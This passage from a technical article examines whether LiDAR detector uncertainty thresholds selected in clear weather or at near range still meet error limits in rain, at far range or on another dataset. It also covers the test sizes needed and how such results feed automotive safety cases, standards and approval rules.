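The guarantee doesn't apply in rain if the selection data comes only from clear days, because rainy frames follow a different distribution. If some rainy frames are added, the guarantee covers only the average over that mix. At one threshold, Patel and Jung measured an FAP of 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. If 10% of the recorded frames were rainy, the average would be 9.8%, which meets a 10% limit. In a region where 30% of frames are rainy, it would be 11.4%. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure probabilities separately for each driving situation. On camera recordings, this revealed local weaknesses that were not visible in a single overall figure.

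Correcting the confidence scores doesn't remove the problem either. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard corrections work on data like those used to fit them but fail to adapt when the data change. The paper's own correction also considers how densely known data cover the features of a detection. It did better with both a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, but that doesn't guarantee reliable scores in a new condition.

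Zhou and Wang show how much a change of condition can affect a statistical guarantee. They divided artificial data into six groups and chose thresholds with guarantees that allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. When every group was in both the calibration and test data, the thresholds exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When the test groups were missing from the calibration data, they exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials. Choosing the strictest threshold that any calibration group needed reduced this to between 0% and 7%. But for one method with a 10% limit, it also cut the share of accepted inputs from 62% to 2%.

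### Three possible outcomes

To test whether the threshold transfers to a new condition, Patel and Jung apply it unchanged to recordings from that condition and calculate a 95% interval for the FAP. The intervals in the table are invented examples for a limit of 10%.

| Outcome | Rule | Example interval |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Whole interval at or below the limit | 4% to 8% |
| Not applicable | Whole interval above the limit | 13% to 21% |
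| Not determined | Interval includes values on both sides | 7% to 14% |

With independent data, the chance of wrongly concluding "applicable" is at most 2.5%, as is the chance of wrongly concluding "not applicable". A result of "not determined" doesn't show that the target holds, since an interval of 9% to 30% would also give that result. If even the strictest candidate threshold fails in the original condition, there is no threshold to transfer.

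The conditions are defined fairly crudely. "Near" and "far" are the two halves of the detections, divided at 34.8 metres on KITTI and 21.4 metres on nuScenes, so "far" begins well short of the 130 metres needed for overtaking. A nuScenes scene counts as rainy if its description contains the word "rain". The validation data have 24 rainy daylight scenes, with 968 frames, compared with 4,449 frames in clear weather. The label doesn't include a rain rate or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. Patel and Jung excluded night scenes to avoid differences in lighting, but the rainy and clear scenes still differ in place and traffic.

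The change-of-dataset test used one ensemble trained on KITTI and another trained on nuScenes, and transferred only the threshold value between them. It therefore tests whether the same value works for two detectors, not how one detector performs in a new place.

Before calculating any outcome, Patel and Jung fixed three target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They also fixed two looser limits, 5% and 10%, to explore where the test would give a decision. They used 10% of the frames to set the candidates and the distance boundary, 45% to select a threshold and 45% to test it. For the change of dataset, they halved each dataset. They repeated each random division five times. The repeats reuse the same recordings, so five matching outcomes show that the result does not depend on the division, but they are not five independent confirmations.

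### Results counted in frames

Patel and Jung first treated every frame as independent. Four pairs of conditions, two directions and two indicators gave 16 transfers. Applying three limits and five divisions to each transfer gave 240 outcomes, of which 168 were either "applicable" or "not applicable". They could not select any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%.

| Transfer | At the 1% limit | At the 10% limit |
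|---|---|---|
| Near to far | Not applicable in one of five divisions (KITTI, *u*_s) | Not applicable in at least four of five, for at least one indicator |
| Far to near | Not applicable in three of five (nuScenes, *u*_e) | Applicable in all five |
| Clear to rain | Never "not applicable" | Not applicable in at least four of five, for at least one indicator |
| Rain to clear | Never "not applicable" | Applicable in all five |
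| nuScenes to KITTI | Not applicable in all five (*u*_s) | Not applicable in all five (*u*_s) |

For the spatial indicator, Patel and Jung found no usable clear-weather threshold at 1% in three of the five divisions, so they had no threshold to apply in rain for those divisions. The 1% column therefore does not show that rain is harmless under a strict limit.

The thresholds that passed at 1% kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the condition where they were used kept a median of at most 33%, so most of this loss comes from the strict limit, not the transfer. The ensemble also missed cars before any threshold was applied, matching 85.8% of the annotated cars on KITTI and 39.8% on nuScenes, where the networks had trained for only about half the usual time. If a threshold kept 29% of those detections, the planner would receive about 25% of the annotated cars on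 KITTI and 12% on nuScenes.

The "wrong" detections also include badly placed boxes on real cars and boxes on unannotated cars. On KITTI, the near-distance threshold for *u*_s at the 10% limit accepted 1,536 wrong boxes that were inside the camera image and hardly overlapped any annotated car. Patel and Jung did not check how many of these were on unannotated cars.

Dividing frames at random can also put neighbouring frames in both the selection and test data. In a further run, Patel and Jung kept each recorded sequence entirely in either the selection or the test data, but still counted frames. Every transfer that had failed in at least four of five divisions did so again, so this overlap does not explain the failures.

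### How AUROC can miss the problem

Researchers often judge an uncertainty indicator by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how AUROC changed in four transfers that failed at the 10% limit.

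| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Wrong share of all detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | *u*_s | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | *u*_s | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | *u*_e | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | *u*_s | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC rose slightly in rain, although the threshold no longer met the limit. AUROC compares one wrong detection with one correct one, so it doesn't depend on the number of each. Suppose a threshold accepts 65% of correct detections and 18% of wrong ones in both clear weather and rain. These acceptance rates are assumed, but the shares of wrong detections come from the table.

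| | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per 1,000 | 670 | 580 |
| Wrong detections per 1,000 | 330 | 420 |
| Correct and accepted | 436 | 377 |
| Wrong and accepted | 59 | 76 |
| Wrong share of accepted detections | 12% | 17% |

The indicator separates correct from wrong detections equally well in both columns, yet the planner receives a larger share of wrong detections in rain. When Patel and Jung pooled the accepted detections from all frames, this share rose from 12% to 17%. The larger number of wrong detections in rain can therefore explain this rise by itself. The FAP rose more steeply, from 9% to 17%, because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames.

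The small increase in AUROC doesn't show that rain improved the indicator, because the values come from one data split and have no confidence intervals, and the rainy frames come from only 24 scenes.

The scale of the indicator shifted between the datasets. The median *u*_s of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold suited to nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. At the 10% limit, that threshold accepted 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI and 8% of those on nuScenes. AUROC can't reveal such a shift because it depends only on the order of the values. A new threshold can correct the shift, but if a larger share of detections is wrong, even the best threshold keeps fewer correct ones at the same limit.

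*Available Guardrails* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in a system that sorts user requests. When 30% of the requests were of a kind the system could not handle, the precision of an old acceptance rule fell to 0.753. Adjusting the rule to the exact new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of the requests.

Patel and Jung introduced the two indicators in a conference paper earlier in 2026, where they relied on AUROC. They now state that the paper used simulated point clouds and produced the ensemble's outputs by perturbation instead of training several networks. They also chose the thresholds on all frames, leaving no separate data to test them. The disagreement between the "networks" depends on how the perturbation is set, so a high AUROC may only reflect that setting. Any high scores in the paper's code repository are therefore not evidence about trained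 networks.

### How many independent drives a test needs

Because frames from one drive are not independent, the developers have to plan a test in independent units, meaning separate recorded sequences.

The minimum follows from the best possible case, in which the test contains no wrong accepted detections at all. Suppose the true FAP is just above the limit *α* and each unit is either entirely free of errors or entirely wrong. The chance that *n* independent units are all free of errors is then about (1 − *α*)^*n*. For this chance to be at most *δ*, the test needs

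*n* ≥ ln(*δ*) / ln(1 − *α*).

With *δ* = 5% and a limit of 10%, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 units. Patel and Jung allow an error probability of 5% for selecting a threshold but only 2.5% for concluding that the threshold is applicable, which raises the number of units needed for the test.

| Limit | Units to select a threshold (5%) | Units to test it (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
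| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

Applying a clear-weather threshold in rain at the 1% limit therefore requires at least 299 clear sequences and 368 rainy ones. A single error raises both numbers considerably. With the p-value Patel and Jung use, one sequence in which every accepted detection is wrong would raise the 299 to 573.

If a safety argument relies on several test results together, the tests must share the allowed error probability. With four conditions, each test could use only 0.625%, which raises the required number from 368 to 505. Tightening the limit increases this number much faster than lowering the error probability does.

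KITTI's validation data come from 45 drives, of which only 20 to 22 were available for selecting a threshold, too few even for the 10% limit. nuScenes has 150 validation scenes, of which 68 were used for selection and 67 for testing, with 9 to 12 rainy scenes in each part. Its distance and clear-weather data include enough scenes only for the 10% limit, and its rain data include too few even for that.

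When Patel and Jung counted sequences instead of frames, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decisive, and all five were "applicable", on nuScenes at the 10% limit. No transfer was "not applicable" on this stricter count, so the frame-based results are a reason to investigate rain but do not prove that the target fails there.

The truth probably lies between the two counts, because frames from one scene are neither identical nor independent. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the effective sample size as

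*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of frames per scene and *ρ* the correlation between them. The rain test in one division had 414 frames from at most 24 scenes, or about 17 per scene. If *ρ* were 0.3, they would be worth about 70 independent frames, enough for a 10% limit but far short of 368. Patel and Jung have not yet estimated this correlation. They also warn that several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous recording, so even scenes are not fully independent.

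A set of 368 rainy sequences, each as long as a nuScenes scene, would last only about two hours. The sequences have to come from separate occasions, however, so a team could not cut them from a single two-hour drive. Only 24 of the 150 nuScenes scenes are rainy daylight scenes, so collecting 368 at that rate would take 2,300 scenes. Going out to record when it rains is more efficient.

### Why whole-vehicle tests need far more driving

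The same formula underlies the best-known argument about test mileage. US roads had about one death per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide this evidence before release.

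Published mileage figures differ because they refer to different claims. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement over human drivers, 5 billion from Volvo for 50%, and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. According to the paper, all three models assume a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The zero-error formula does not need this assumption.

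By comparison, 368 sequences of 20 seconds at 50 km/h cover only about 100 kilometres. The distance is so short because the claim is much weaker. If the planner receives five boxes per frame at ten frames a second and 1% of them are wrong, it receives one wrong box every two seconds. Tracking may remove many of these, but the detector test can't show how many remain or how often they cause dangerous braking. Patel and Jung don't derive their limits from an acceptance criterion for the vehicle, so meeting the 1% limit wouldn't by itself show that the risk is acceptable.

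### Missed objects need their own limit

A limit on wrong detections doesn't limit missed objects. If the software rejected every box, the FAP would be zero and the car would drive without detecting anything. In the motorway example, the slower vehicle in fog might have a box that three networks support with low confidence. Rejecting that box helps meet the target but removes the planner's only warning from the LiDAR.

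Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, the minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner. Testers can check it with the same kind of interval and use the same formula to find the minimum number of sequences. For example, if the target allows 5% of cars to be missed, a test needs at least 72 independent sequences in each condition.

Learn then Test can apply both limits at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate a p-value for each limit and use the larger one, so a candidate threshold passes only if it meets both. The search can't begin with the strictest threshold, since that one would fail the limit on missed cars, but the method allows several starting points if they share the error probability. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold, and the developers cannot show with their data that the detector meets both limits.

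Some targets cannot be met at any threshold. A threshold can only remove detections, so the nuScenes ensemble could never retain more than the 39.8% of annotated cars it found before any rejection. If the second target required detecting half of the cars, the developers would have to improve the detector or exclude cars that do not matter, such as very distant ones, from the count.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a 20% limit on the share of objects a camera detector may miss, then counted the false alarms. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night-time thresholds met the limit again, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. These figures don't apply to LiDAR, because darkness affects cameras far more, but a LiDAR detector in fog faces the same trade-off between missed objects and false alarms.

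To let users choose the balance, Taylor and colleagues propose a setting *λ*, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. The software would keep a box if its estimated probability of being a real object is at least

1 / (1 + *λ*).

With *λ* = 4, for example, the rule would keep every box with a probability of 20% or more. It depends on these probabilities being right, but bad weather can distort them too.

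## Turning test results into a safety argument

A detector test gives an error rate for one condition. To decide whether a car may drive in rain, its manufacturer also needs to know how often the car meets a slower vehicle in rain, what happens when the detector finds that vehicle too late, and whether the car can detect when the rain is heavier than in the tests. A safety case combines this information in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

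### One claim about rain

Take the claim that in rain of up to 10 mm/h, missed vehicles do not cause unreasonable risk. The hazard is that the car runs into a slower or stationary vehicle in its lane. The relevant error is a late detection, meaning that the vehicle ahead has no stable box by the time the car has to brake. The law of total probability combines the error rates for the different conditions:

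*P*(late) = Σ *P*(late | condition *i*) · *P*(condition *i*).

*P*(condition *i*) is the share of encounters with a slower vehicle that happen in that condition. The share of driving time would be the wrong weight, because rain also changes the traffic. Each encounter must fall under exactly one condition. The values below are invented.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Late detections per million encounters in this condition | Contribution to the total |
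|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |
| Rain up to 2 mm/h | 7% | 20 | 1.4 |
| Rain of 2 to 10 mm/h | 2.5% | 200 | 5.0 |
| Heavier rain | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50.0 |

Suppose the car has one such encounter every 50 kilometres, 10% of late detections end in a crash, and the acceptance criterion allows one crash per 20 million kilometres. The total of 65.4 late detections per million encounters then gives one crash per 7.6 million kilometres, which fails the criterion. Heavier rain makes up 0.5% of the encounters but causes 76% of the late detections. If the car never drives itself in heavier rain, 15.4 late detections remain, and the rate falls to one crash per 32 million kilometres.

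This average still doesn't prove the claim. In rain of 2 to 10 mm/h, the car would crash once per 2.5 million kilometres, eight times as often as the criterion allows, which dry driving offsets in the average. The manufacturer could reply that people also crash more often in rain, and derive a separate criterion from wet-weather crash statistics. But passengers in a rainy city face the risk in rain more often than the average suggests. Before seeing any results, the developers should therefore decide whether the criterion applies to the average or to each condition.

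Each part of the argument needs its own evidence.

| Part of the argument | Simulated evidence | Real evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters in each rain band | None | Weather records and fleet data | Traffic in another city may react differently to rain |
| Late detections in each band | The same encounters in dry air and at 2 and 10 mm/h | Separate drives with a rain gauge and known vehicle positions | Water on the sensor cover; spray |
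| Share of late detections that end in a crash | Driving runs in which software deletes boxes | Braking tests on a wet track | Other sensors may fail at the same moment |
| The car stops driving itself above 10 mm/h | Recorded showers replayed to the rain monitor | Drives through showers | Sudden local downpours |
| The list of causes is complete | Random variation of scenarios | Fleet monitoring | Scenarios that nobody has considered |

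The late-detection rate is the hardest to establish. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 200 per million encounters in rain of 2 to 10 mm/h, a team would need about 15,000 independent real encounters without a late detection. A simulator can run that many, but simulated encounters count only within the range of conditions where the simulator has correctly predicted real losses. In practice, the team would use real drives mainly to check the simulator, and a second sensor could make the argument less dependent on the LiDAR detector.

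*CUBICS* also weights error rates by condition, and the uncertainty in its result reflects how little data some conditions have. Its camera detector found 65% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The 95% interval for 5 of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, even if all 22 are independent. Across all people in the test set, the method assigned about 21 times as much uncertainty to the weighted estimate as to an estimate from pooled data, although the expected recall was the same.

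### From missed frames to a crash

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, work out how errors in single frames lead to crashes, a step that earlier safety cases had left informal. For each hazard, they multiply three bounds:

crash probability ≤ exposure to the situation × probability of a dangerous series of errors × probability that the series causes a crash.

They then split the middle term by conditions that affect perception, such as lighting, using the same total-probability formula. If every bound at the bottom of the argument holds, the bound at the top follows by arithmetic, so reviewers can concentrate on the test results and assumptions at the bottom. Rain fits this scheme less neatly than lighting because it also lengthens the braking distance, so it affects both the errors and their consequences.

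Their worked example uses PointPillars on KITTI. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, and its tracking software remembers the vehicle for nine missed frames. In the worst case, five more missed frames interrupt braking for long enough to cause a collision. Salay and colleagues therefore treat 14 or more misses as dangerous in an approach of up to 55 frames. If each frame is missed independently with probability *p*, then

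*P*(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, *l*) · *p*^*l* · (1 − *p*)^(55 − *l*), for *l* = 14 to 55.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit of the 99% interval | Probability of 14 or more misses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 objects within 40 m | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| More than 10 objects within 40 m | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the result is about 0.01% per approach. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of it because 67 frames leave a lot of uncertainty, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars there. This calculation understates the uncertainty, since a miss rate of 4.5% means only three missed frames, too few for the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues use. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 15% for the miss rate and a 3.6% probability of a dangerous series. Rain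 data would have the same weakness if there were only a few frames.

Salay and colleagues assume a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, so their upper bound is one crash per 5,000 kilometres. They also assume that every dangerous series ends in a crash, which makes the bound cautious rather than an estimate of the real crash rate. But the bound is far too high to support a release.

The assumption of independence, by contrast, can make the estimated risk too low. If the 5.2% arose because the detector missed one car in nineteen throughout the approach, the probability of a dangerous series would be about 5%, some 500 times higher than under independence. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this for unusual cars, but suggest that errors caused by precipitation can be independent from frame to frame. That is plausible for single raindrops, but not for a plume of spray or a wet sensor cover.

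The example covers one hazard in clear summer daylight and leaves the risk from all other hazards unknown. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, to estimate what a list of hazards leaves out. But those crashes involved human drivers, who don't mistake spray for a vehicle the way a LiDAR detector might.

### A complete safety case in a simulator

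*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. A radar first detects an object on a collision course, and a camera network then decides whether it is a pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that runs from safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment, and requires 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

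The ODD is deliberately small: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and no dirt on the sensors. The team kept three of the eight simulated pedestrian figures out of training and used them for the final verification, which therefore tested new figures but in the same simulated world. The objects that should not trigger braking were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, so the results don't show whether SMIRK would brake for a deer or a rubbish bin. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of such negative examples among the project's lessons.

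The SMIRK safety case also shows that one number can decide whether a system passes. The written requirement is that at most 1% of five-frame sequences have more than one missed frame. The results section uses a limit of 3% and reports the measured 2.3% as a pass. One of the two limits is presumably a mistake, but SMIRK fails the requirement as written.

Another team could reuse the structure for rain, but it would have to extend the ODD, the data requirements and the tests. It would also have to show that the simulated results hold on real roads, which SMIRK never needed to do.

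### ISO/PAS 8800 and approval rules

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with activities for AI components, including safety requirements for the component, dataset management, testing, a safety argument and monitoring in use. Patel and Jung point out that if an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, its developers have to identify this limit and report it to the team developing the larger system. A supplier whose detector meets its target in dry air but not in rain above 10 mm/h therefore has to report that limit, so that the vehicle manufacturer can slow the car, add a sensor or exclude heavier rain.

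The document also lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO must convert into another type of document or withdraw within six years. For the whole vehicle, ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems.

Approval rules leave most decisions about weather to the manufacturer. Under Annex II of the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer sets measurable limits for the ODD, and the system has to recognise conditions such as rain, snow and fog. If the vehicle leaves its ODD, it has to bring itself to a safe state, for example by stopping. The 2022 text gives one fatality per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. A manufacturer that adopts this criterion has to divide the allowed fatality rate among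 all hazards, so missed vehicles in rain can account for only a small part of it. The new UN regulation also requires the manufacturer to provide a safety case.

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a driving system before sale. States can add their own requirements. For example, California's 2018 rules for deploying driverless cars required manufacturers to name any conditions, such as snow, fog or wet roads, in which the system could not operate reliably. None of these rules sets a minimum recall for a LiDAR detector in rain.

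### Choices after a failed test

If the detector fails in heavier rain, its developers can first try retraining it, but the published gains are modest. Training on real snow recovered about a third of the AP lost in the matched Canadian drives, and training on simulated fog recovered about a tenth of the AP PointPillars lost in dense fog. After retraining, the developers also have to repeat the clear-weather tests.

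Filtering out the false points is quicker to try, but a filter can't restore points the sensor never recorded, and it may delete the few real points on a distant cyclist. Filtering helped on the Michigan snow recordings but hardly at all on the Canadian ones.

Radar loses little signal in fog, so it can find vehicles that LiDAR misses. How much adding radar lowers the risk depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose the LiDAR detector is late in 1% of encounters in heavier rain. If the radar independently fails in 1% of encounters, both fail in 1 of 10,000. If the radar instead fails in 20% of the encounters where the LiDAR detector is late, both fail in 1 of 500. Stationary vehicles are a particular concern because many radar systems suppress stationary echoes to avoid braking for bridges and signs.

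Slowing down gives the detector more time. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², a car that reliably detects a stationary vehicle at 40 metres can drive at up to 52 km/h. If heavier rain cuts that distance to 25 metres, the limit is 39 km/h. But a lower speed can make another hazard worse. If the car in the overtaking example passes the cyclist at 50 km/h instead of 60, it needs 4.8 seconds instead of 3.6, and has to detect the oncoming truck at 160 metres instead of 130. It is safer to stay behind the cyclist in that case.

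The manufacturer can also exclude heavier rain from the ODD. In the calculation at the start of this section, this brings the average within the criterion, provided the car detects that the rain exceeds the limit in at least 81% of encounters in heavier rain. That figure assumes late detections are no more common when the rain monitor fails than when it works, but spray could cause errors in both the monitor and the object detector.

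If a test was too small to be conclusive, Patel and Jung recommend treating the condition as not verified and recording more independent data. They add that if rain has its own detector threshold, errors in the rain signal must count towards the permitted error rate.

### What run-time monitors miss

A car can estimate the weather from a rain sensor, a visibility meter or the LiDAR's own false points. The false-point method needs calibration for each LiDAR model, since one LiDAR at Darmstadt recorded very few false points even in rain that hid the test boards. A monitor that counted that LiDAR's false points might miss rain that was shortening the LiDAR's range.

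Errors in the weather label also distort the evidence a fleet collects. *CUBICS* deliberately mislabeled clear-day results as other conditions and found that the estimates became too optimistic, especially where data were scarce. If 1% of its 4,242 clear-day observations were mislabeled as fog and added to the 22 real fog observations, apparent recall in fog would rise from 23% to about 50%.

Another type of monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested such monitors on PointPillars, which had mistaken a bike rack for a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86. They inserted unfamiliar objects into KITTI scans and tried to separate them from ordinary road users. A simple method that flags detections with a low class score reached an AUROC of 0.90.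 At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 34% of the other.

The AUROC was 0.96 for simulated objects from CARLA, but only 0.83 for both real background objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians and unusual vehicles from Waymo recordings. A test with simulated objects alone would have overstated this monitor's performance. Huang and colleagues inserted only objects that PointPillars detected, and they did not test bad weather. Their monitors score the detector's boxes, so they can't flag a car that the detector misses in heavy rain.

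SMIRK's monitor examines the whole camera image and rejects detections when the image looks unfamiliar. In the verification images with pedestrians or objects within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to brake. The miss rate still stayed below SMIRK's 7% limit. Borg and colleagues had reason to worry about false braking, because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can hardly counteract unwanted braking. In a driverless car, nobody can brake for the missed pedestrian, so the same trade-off could be unacceptable.

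### Services that stop for the weather

Driverless taxi companies already use weather limits. When California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, it excluded rides in heavy rain, heavy fog, hail, sleet and snow. A term such as "heavy rain" needs a number before software can enforce it. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area after a flash flood warning. *Robotaxis must improve sensor infrastructure to weather climate risk* (Leggett, 2026) describes extreme weather as a material risk for robotaxi companies.

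An official warning gives the operator a clear reason to stop the whole fleet, but it can't replace a monitor in the car, because a short downpour on one street may not trigger a warning. Pausing the fleet also doesn't show how well the LiDAR detector works in rain. In a flood, the water may be too deep to drive through even if the detector finds every vehicle.
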